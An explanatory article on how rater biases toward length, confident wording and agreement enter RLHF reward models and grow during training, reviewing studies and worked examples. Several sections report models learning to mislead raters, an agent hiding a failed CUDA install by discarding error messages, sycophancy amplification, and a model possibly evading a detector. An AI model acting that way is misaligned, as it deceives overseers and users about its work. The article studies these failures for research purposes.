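# How biases in reward models mislead the human raters who judge AI outputs

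## How human judgments train a model, and how the model reaches the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's opinions of its answers. Before this stage, the model has learned little more than to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not helpful or truthful. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "a good answer" that a computer could optimize, but people can usually recognize the better of two answers with far less effort than it would take to write a good one. So developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the score that the language model learns to raise.

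The people who choose, called raters, may be paid annotators, subject experts, or ordinary users who vote on what they see. If raters tend to favor long, confident, or neatly formatted answers, those answers score higher, the language model produces more of them, and the next raters read them.

### One preference pair, from start to finish

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. Answer A is long, opens with "Sure!", puts key phrases in bold, and falsely credits the reds and purples to a special "autumn hormone". Answer B correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that plants stop producing chlorophyll as the days get shorter, so other pigments show through.

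Suppose a rater who is in a hurry and knows no botany sees both answers and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label "A" make up one preference pair.

Next comes the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from the results of their matches:

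P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would pick A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

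Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 because the rater chose A, and it would have been 1.31 if the rater had chosen B. Raters' biases also enter the scores at this step. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits those labels is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The longer answer then scores about 0.4 points higher because of its length, and those points can't be distinguished in the score from points for being correct.

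The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using this method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model strayed from its starting version, to limit the damage from optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model. A small bias in the human labels can grow during this stage.

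The human judgments that train reward models are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Two raters agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some raters' rankings predicted the other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

Finally, developers have the improved model write new answers and ask raters to label them, so the raters judge a model that earlier labels shaped. This was only partly true of InstructGPT, because most of its comparisons still came from versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Later practice relies more on answers from updated models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that labels are most useful when they are for answers from the current family of models, and cites 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2.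 Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs, so the raters' biases enter it directly.

### Quality, approval and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three things that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is good, whether a rater approved it, and how highly the reward model scored it. R* stands for what developers really want, such as a correct answer, and usually comes from a group of experts with no time limit. R^human is one person's judgment under a time limit. R^train is the automatic reward used in training. Developers use approval as a substitute for quality because careful checking costs too much, and they use the score as a substitute for approval because they can't consult a person at every step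 of training.

All three can differ on the leaf question. Answer A is false. A skilled rater would reject it, but the hurried one approved it. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored A at −3.0312 and B at −3.0468. Shinoda and colleagues present this as a case of the reward model scoring the better-formatted answer higher, but under the formula, the gap of 0.0156 gives only a 50.4% probability that a rater prefers A. Whether so small a gap matters depends on what the developer does next. When Shinoda and colleagues use reward models to build training data, they score five answers and keep the top one as "preferred" and the bottom one as "dispreferred", without recording the margin between them.

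In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, student raters with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average, but the training reward required it to pass only the two easiest. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward and at 0.49 with actual correctness. With only ten students, the difference is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if raters were approving programs that passed a quick check.

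A preference label is even weaker than a verdict of "correct", because it is relative. Lambert points out that a rater can choose the least bad answer even when all of them are wrong. That label will look the same as a label given to an excellent answer.

### Spurious features and fair preferences

A feature of an answer is spurious when it affects judgments without making the answer better for the purpose at hand. The main difficulty is judging what makes an answer better for that purpose. Adding the oven temperature to a recipe makes it longer and better. Opening with three paragraphs on the joys of baking also makes it longer, but does not help someone who is ready to bake. If raters choose the longer recipe in both cases, the dataset records the same label. An observer cannot tell from the label alone whether the rater valued the temperature or the appearance of thoroughness. Finding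 out requires further evidence, such as a counterfactual pair, in which the content stays fixed and only the length changes.

Readers also have different purposes, so a preference for detail is not a mistake just because another reader doesn't share it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too wordy, and that caution welcome in a safety-critical setting can irritate in casual conversation.

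*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely decide who determines what counts as a better output. Raters might be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They might be supplying evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they might have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. The raters' role affects how developers should treat a preference for long answers. If the designers want brevity and raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, the preference is an error that the designers may overrule, but if the raters have authority, it is closer to a vote. InstructGPT's developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, yet they told raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from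 such an instruction whose standard to apply.

Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate dimensions and deciding the rater's role in each, which seems right for the cases here. A rater's preference about length could count as a vote, while the same rater's opinion on leaf pigments would count only as evidence, and as weak evidence if the rater knows no botany.

Some labels may also express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioral research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, forming a view on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This evidence concerns judgments of harm and does not automatically apply to length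 or formatting, but it is a reason to require support for the claim that raters simply like a given feature.

### Why raters take shortcuts

In the question-answering half of Wen and colleagues' study, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters therefore have to rely on something quicker than reading the full text, and psychologists described several such shortcuts long before chatbots existed.

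Because of the halo effect, a tidy layout may lead a rater to give an answer a higher mark for accuracy. In "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings" (1920), Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character were correlated far more than separate traits should be. Ease of reading can also affect judgments of accuracy. In "Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth" (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that stood out well or badly from the background. People more often judged the statements true when the colors made them easier to read.

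Anchoring is the tendency of a suggested answer to pull later judgments toward it. In "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant, yet the median guess was 25 when it stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. None of these experiments involved AI, so they make such effects plausible in raters but don't show how large those effects are.

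### Two routes from the model to the rater

A model's bias can reach a rater through the answers being judged. After a round or two of RLHF, those answers come from a model already trained on earlier raters' choices. Both candidates usually share the model's habits, so a rater who dislikes bold headings can only pick the answer with fewer of them. In some setups, the rater also sees the model's writing before making a judgment. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater talks with the model and chooses between two replies. By common practice, the conversation then continues from the chosen reply. Lambert also asks whether the person who writes the prompt should label the answers, since a model's answers may flatter the person who asked.

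The other route is rater assistance, in which a model gives the rater material about the answers, such as a label, critique or verdict, to consider while judging. Developers offer it because some outputs are too hard for an unaided person to check. But raters may anchor on it, and if the assisting model learned from the same raters' labels, it may share the bias the rater was supposed to catch. Developers can hide a verdict until the rater has chosen, but they have to show the rater the answers being judged.

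Some raters also use AI tools on their own initiative. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs after using AI tools to do it, and that agencies with upwards of 10,000 contractors audit staff for this. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, credits the story to the news site 404 Media. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better no longer provides an independent check on chatbots, though it is unknown how much the contractors' use of AI tools changed any ratings.

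### How companies collect ratings now

Most large developers buy preference data from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but reward-model training commonly keeps only which answer they preferred. Companies also collect votes and thumbs-up clicks in their products. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, says that data work platforms supply workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that training data may also include user feedback.

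Rating work increasingly goes to professionals. dev.ua, citing Business Insider, reports that nearly 1,000 software engineers give feedback on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and that two of them described pay of $280 for a task of about an hour. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) links the shift to a worry that ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on experts who write detailed criteria for good work. The feature follows Katya, a writer who took such a job through the vendor Mercor and never learned which company's AI she was training. Her second project, grading chats for tone and instruction-following, began on a Sunday evening 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Katya is only one worker, but *Ghost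 Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions, all of which encourage shortcuts.

Outsiders can see very little of this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is an exception. It documents 3,603 raters in five countries, their hourly rates of $28 to $90, and the instruction to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model that comes with both its full human preference data and the methods behind that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose, including their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that drop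 may come from changes to the index's questions and list of companies.

Chalkidis (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Decoding Alignment* by reading the published documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Nearly all the useful detail on raters dates from 2022 and 2023. Only Anthropic released preference data from its own pipeline, about 160,000 pairs from an early project. Developers such as Meta and Alibaba now acknowledge that models generate most of their training data, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the survey do not explain what part human labels still play.

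## Why a small lean in the labels can grow in training

A lean that hardly shows in raters' choices can become obvious in the answers of a model trained on them, even when the reward model predicts those choices perfectly. Some invented raters make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let their choices depend on an answer's quality, q, and its length, L, through the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that a rater picks A over B = [q(A) − q(B)] + 0.25 × [L(A) − L(B)]

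Log-odds, also called the logit, are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. One unit of length is one standard deviation, the usual spread in length among the starting model's answers to a prompt. One unit of quality is the lead that wins 73% of comparisons between answers of equal length. All the numbers in this example, including the weight of 0.25, are illustrative, not measured.

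If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one wins 56% of the time, because sigmoid(0.25) is about 0.56. It would take around 500 such pairs to reliably distinguish that rate from a coin toss.

### From 56% to 73%

Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

average of r − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence, so with a small β the model can move a long way for a modest gain in reward.

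For a single prompt, the best solution has a simple form, a standard result on which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build their analysis:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the result, call the distribution on the right π*. The objective then equals β ln Z − β × KL(trained model, π*). Since β ln Z is constant and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective peaks exactly where the trained model equals π*.

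Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, one of them a standard deviation longer. The longer one's reward is 0.25 higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.25), and the model writes it 56% of the time, just as often as raters pick it. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds by exp(1), and the longer answer appears 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it appears 92% of the time. Raters pick the longer answer only 56% of the time in all three cases, but its score is always higher, and training optimizes for the score.

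A real model chooses among countless answers, so suppose instead that quality and length vary independently among the starting model's answers, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian). Multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential moves it sideways without changing its width, and completing the square gives the distance:

shift in a feature's mean = weight × variance / β

Suppose quality has a variance of 0.1, length has a variance of 1, and β = 0.25. Mean quality rises by 1 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, and mean length by 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1.0. The typical new answer is then longer than 84% of the old ones. Length rises more than quality despite its smaller weight because the starting model's answers vary much more in length, which gives training more variation to select from.

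When raters compare a typical new answer with a typical old one, the log-odds that they prefer the new one are 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.65, so they choose it about 66% of the time. Quality alone would give about 60%. A developer who took the 66% as a measure of quality would estimate the improvement at 0.65 instead of 0.4.

Quality still rises by 0.4, as it would have at the same β if raters had been indifferent to length. But the lean toward length reduces the gain in quality when developers limit how far the model may move. The new model is at a KL divergence of 1.3 from the old one, with 0.8 from the move in quality and 0.5 from the move in length. If the full 1.3 had gone into quality, quality would have risen by 0.51.

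All of this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of two independent features, that the reward model has learned the weights exactly, and that training reaches its optimum. Independence is the easiest assumption to drop. If better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.3, mean length rises by about 1.4. It would still rise by about 0.4 if raters had no lean toward length, so a model becoming wordier in training doesn't by itself prove that raters are biased.

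Lamparth and colleagues analyze a similar Gaussian case with three features, which they say is not meant as an empirical model of RLHF. They use it to prove that the starting model can determine the outcome of correcting a reward model. Suppose a developer corrects a reward model for length and checks the correction on a fixed set of test answers. Depending only on which model the developer then trains, the correction can work cleanly, work but also change another spurious feature, shift the bias to that feature without improving quality, or make the answers worse. The test scores are the same in all four cases, so no benchmark that relies on those answers can distinguish them.

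### What the labels leave open

The example has so far assumed that length is worth nothing. But a second group of raters could benefit from it, perhaps because a longer answer saves them a follow-up question. If each standard deviation of length is worth 0.25 to these raters, true quality for them is q + 0.25L. If they choose on true quality alone, their choice probabilities for every possible pair are identical to those of the first group, who were misled. An observer with unlimited preference labels could not tell which group had supplied them. Both groups' labels would produce the same reward model and the same trained model, but the result would be worth 0.65 to the raters who like length and 0.4 to those it misled.

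More data of the same kind can't help, because preference labels don't record why raters chose as they did. In the formal test that Lamparth and colleagues use, a feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. The developer can't run this test because it requires the true reward, which they don't have.

Gold labels can help show whether the raters were misled. The developer gives some of the same pairs to careful raters with enough time and expertise, and fits the same formula to their choices. If the weight on length falls from 0.25 to about zero, the hurried raters were probably misled. If it stays at 0.25, either length is valuable or the careful raters share the bias. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies a related question, how to divide a limited budget between true labels and cheaper preference judgments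 on AI outputs. In its setting, some true labels are necessary, and an estimate built on preferences alone is inconsistent, meaning it may not approach the right value however much data the developer buys.

Another way is to take a counterfactual pair, one version plain and the other padded, and randomly choose which one each rater sees next to a competing answer. If the padded version wins more often, length caused the difference, not the extra facts that long answers tend to contain. To call this effect a mistake, the developer must still assume that padding is worthless to readers, or test this, for instance by checking whether the padded version helps them do the task better.

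Hiring more raters per pair doesn't solve the problem either, because the lean doesn't average out. If five of the invented raters vote on two equally good answers, the majority picks the longer one 62% of the time. With 101 raters, the figure is about 90%. Majority votes also strengthen the preference for quality, so the balance between length and quality stays roughly the same. For close pairs, a majority vote of five nearly doubles the log-odds, and doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β.

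Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that rater errors cancel if they are independent and center on the right answer. An error that persistently points the same way survives aggregation, even if no rater influences another. They hypothesize that stress could produce such an error. Raters who work under the same distressing conditions may come to favor the same kinds of answer, and their agreement would then look like reliability. Most public evidence of strain, however, comes from content moderation, not preference ranking. Better evidence that some errors have a direction comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that raters' inconsistency on value questions was systematically biased one way.

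### Raters who see only part of the work

With enough time, a rater could read a long answer to the end, but much of what an AI agent does when it runs commands and edits files never appears on the rater's screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only a log. The rater estimates how likely each possible history behind a log is, and prefers the log whose histories have the higher average value, weighted by those probabilities. Standard RLHF ignores these estimates and assumes the rater saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the agent's behavior looks to the rater.

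In one example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on Nvidia's chips. The CUDA installation can fail, and the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who seldom suspects a hidden failure prefers a log that doesn't mention CUDA to one that shows an error, and training then favors discarding the errors.

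Too much suspicion also does damage. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the normal log doesn't show successful installations. The agent can choose a detailed log instead, but the user would rather not have to read it. Training favors the detailed log if the rater suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the installation, and it favors skipping the installation if the rater is too trusting.

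Lang and colleagues name each kind of failure. An agent shows deceptive inflation, relative to a better agent, if it looks better to the rater and causes the rater to overestimate it by more on average. It shows overjustification if it reduces the rater's underestimate but also has lower true value, as with the detailed log. Their main theorem is that an agent that only looks optimal to the rater must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal agent that looks worse to the rater.

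An agent's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The agent that RLHF favors has a higher apparent value than the truly optimal agent but a lower true value. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the optimal agent, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes a single rater with fixed values who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic about real people. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent tends to behave would not be fooled on average. The model also leaves out the reports that agents commonly write for the rater, and these reports would seem to make matters worse.

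The NumPy example is also relevant to the invented raters. A rater may prefer a long answer that shows every step because they would otherwise doubt that the model had done the steps, while a user who trusted the model more would prefer the short version. The preference for length would then be a reasonable response to seeing too little of the model's work, and training the model to write shorter answers would not fix that.

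A developer could try to correct for what raters can't see by modeling their beliefs, though no one has such a model for a real rater. The correction works in the NumPy example, where the rater's choices and a correct model of their beliefs determine what the rater values. It fails in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be discarded. The rater's choices show only the average value of those two outcomes, so a reward model could assign an absurdly high value to discarding errors and still fit every label. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial rater. The agent learned the best behavior in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that where the labels determine the rater's values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead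 only to small mistakes about those values.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, in the sense of endorsing a user's false belief, grows by the same mechanism as length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how much any behavior changes in training. When the optimization pressure is weak, it reduces to

change in the behavior ≈ covariance(behavior, reward) / β

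where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. In the length example, the covariance is 0.25 and β is 0.25, which gives the shift of 1.0 again.

An answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, so training acts on the odds of agreement. If agreeing answers always score 0.25 higher than answers that correct the user, and β is still 0.25, training multiplies those odds by 2.7. A model that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time ends up at 40%, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%. Training has very little to amplify in a model that almost always answers correctly whatever the user believes, as Shapira and colleagues also point out.

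When training optimizes strongly for reward, average scores no longer reliably predict how the model will change. Even if answers that correct the user score higher on average, a few answers that agree with the user can score so high that they dominate training and shift the model toward agreement. A similar effect occurs in best-of-N selection, where the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the outcome depends more on which kind of answer is common among the very highest scores.

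To trace the reward gap back to raters, Shapira and colleagues take pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

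Agreeing answers can therefore score lower on average than a correction even when a majority of raters prefer them in most pairs. Suppose there are ten equally common agreeing answers and one correction. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is outrageous, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds for the agreeing answers are 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.28, which puts their average score below the correction's.

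Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is stronger when people label answers to their own prompts, since they are the most likely to share the misconception. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. This change is a penalty on agreeing answers, which would be exactly 0.25 in the example above. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to evade the detector during training.

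The researchers tested the direction of the effect with publicly available reward models. They used questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory requires, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts as N increased, and rarer on the others, which were the majority.

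### How large the effect is

These results show that if a feature raises the reward and varies among the starting model's answers, the optimum contains more of it. The size of the change depends on β, the feature's weight in the reward and its spread among the starting model's answers, and reasonable guesses about these give very different results. In the length example, doubling β halves both shifts. If quality had a variance of 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would rise by 1.6 while length still rose by 1.0, and few people would object to the longer answers.

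Actual training also differs from the theory because reward models learn from a finite number of labels and training usually stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues, who assume unlimited data and exact optimization, acknowledge that these differences could change the amount of amplification. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have only a plan for measuring the effect of stress among raters.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It directly measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and its developers tested it on several training setups. Even a good account of which traits spread would not show how raters respond to them. Learning that requires showing people a trained model's answers, as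 Wen and colleagues did when they found that raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.

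## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

Counterfactual pairs can show whether presentation sways raters if the two answers differ only in presentation. Language models can easily write an answer in both confident and hesitant prose, but a model told to sound hesitant also tends to write less or to write about something else. Most experiments on raters changed some of the content along with the presentation, which limits what we can conclude from them.

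### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The models received either no style instruction, as a baseline, or one of four instructions that raters never saw: to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, to use simple words, as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. These five conditions produced 1,500 outputs.

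Crowd workers marked each output for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. Other groups of workers scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, or for assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals to answer, these shares of outputs contained a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
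|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the researchers found more in the assertive answers. The two groups disagreed in the same way about how often answers misrepresented the user's request. An answer's complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

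The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' rates widened by 17 percentage points from cautious to assertive answers, but about 12 of those points come from the rise in the researchers' rate from 12.5% to 24.6%. That rise could be due to chance, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs per condition. They also knew the hypothesis. The drop in the crowd's rate from 7.1% to 2.2% is more reliable because it is based on several times as many outputs.

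The drop is harder to attribute to tone, because the instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Cohere's Command gave a disclaimer that it knew little about the drink and instructions for making regular gin, while the assertive version gave a recipe for sloe gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, yet crowd workers reported more errors in them. Tone could explain this, but so could a general impression that the cautious answers were bad, since the workers also marked 14.6% of them as irrelevant, compared with 3.9% of the assertive ones.

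The workers probably rushed these judgments. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay was £0.60 per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. The median worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading two answers and making fourteen yes-or-no decisions.

Assertive answers also received slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious ones received the lowest. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68 across outputs, though raters may have called an answer assertive partly because it was good. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence about RLHF, because the two models differ in many other ways.

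Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, controlled the content better. They showed 179 people in the United States a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer to each question stayed the same, but the explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each participant saw a question only once, in one style, and the researchers balanced the styles across participants.

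People trusted the answer more at each step up in stated confidence. The Bayes factor was above 100 in all three groups of participants, meaning that the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording affected trust than if it didn't, though this doesn't measure how large the effect was. Most participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they followed the model's answer 82% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 itself was right 52% of the time.

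Even here, the explanations differed in more than tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is option A, their velocity. The short "not sure" explanation expressed doubt about A and then gave D as the correct answer, so readers had good reason to trust it less.

Responding to confident wording can also be sensible if the wording indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Language models have an internal estimate of this, which researchers can read from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest model by keeping only the judgments in which the wording matched this estimate. They measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more credence than a randomly chosen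 wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.59 with GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations and 0.69 with matched wording. The researchers tuned the matching rule on the same data, which inflates the second figure, but the average over all the settings they tried was still 0.65.

Confidence is therefore a spurious feature only when it no longer correlates with accuracy. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right, would weaken that correlation, and the raters' habit of trusting confident answers would then mislead them.

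A newer experiment, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), gave 129 people two wordings of the same scientific finding, one by a human author and one by a language model, and asked which stated the claim more confidently. It didn't test whether the wording would make people more likely to believe a false claim or prefer an answer that contained it.

### Length and planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length and correct grammar directly against factual accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways each, then edited the answers by hand where needed. Some answers were correct, and others contained deliberate factual errors or the language mistakes of an English learner. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga",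 a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The raters were 377 crowd workers, who judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, who judged 200. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, although a degree doesn't make someone an expert on the question they are judging. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the chess rating system. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 174 points corresponds to winning 73% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

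| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, about 100 words, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from the crowd by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. These ratings imply that the crowd would prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that they would prefer the short correct answer about 69% of the time, but they also rated a long answer with one minor error above it.

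The crowd and the experts hardly agreed on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08. Some crowd workers may have clicked at random, even though the page made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Random clicking pulls all ratings toward the starting value of 1000, so it could explain why the crowd's ratings were so close together. Random clicking alone would not make length matter more than truth, because it would shrink the effects of both.

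The crowd may have preferred longer answers for their content rather than their length. Cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 removes suggestions as well as words, and someone who wants advice on stress may reasonably want more of it. The clearer failure is that the crowd marked answers down so little for major errors, some of which, like Floga, could be spotted without research.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave no explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the answer after a short explanation than after none (Bayes factor above 100), and more confident still after a long one (Bayes factor 25).

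The added text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no difference by about four to one. Since the underlying answers were equally accurate at every length, the extra confidence was unjustified. This is the best evidence that length itself misleads people, though the participants estimated probabilities and did not choose between two answers. Steyvers and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to longer, open-ended answers.

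Hosking and colleagues plotted quality scores against answer length but didn't vary length themselves. Scores rose with length up to a point and then fell, partly because long answers contained more repetition. Raters reported more factual errors in both very short and very long answers. This curve can't separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever else changes with it, but it is a reason not to assume that raters always want more text.

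### First impressions and checklists

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. A worker might see a request to summarize one article above a summary of another. The mismatches were a check for inattention, and workers correctly gave the mismatched answer the lower score over 97% of the time.

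However, raters also marked mismatched answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. This is the halo effect that Thorndike saw in officers' ratings. Mismatching the prompt is a cleaner manipulation than changing the tone, because it can't add a factual error to the answer.

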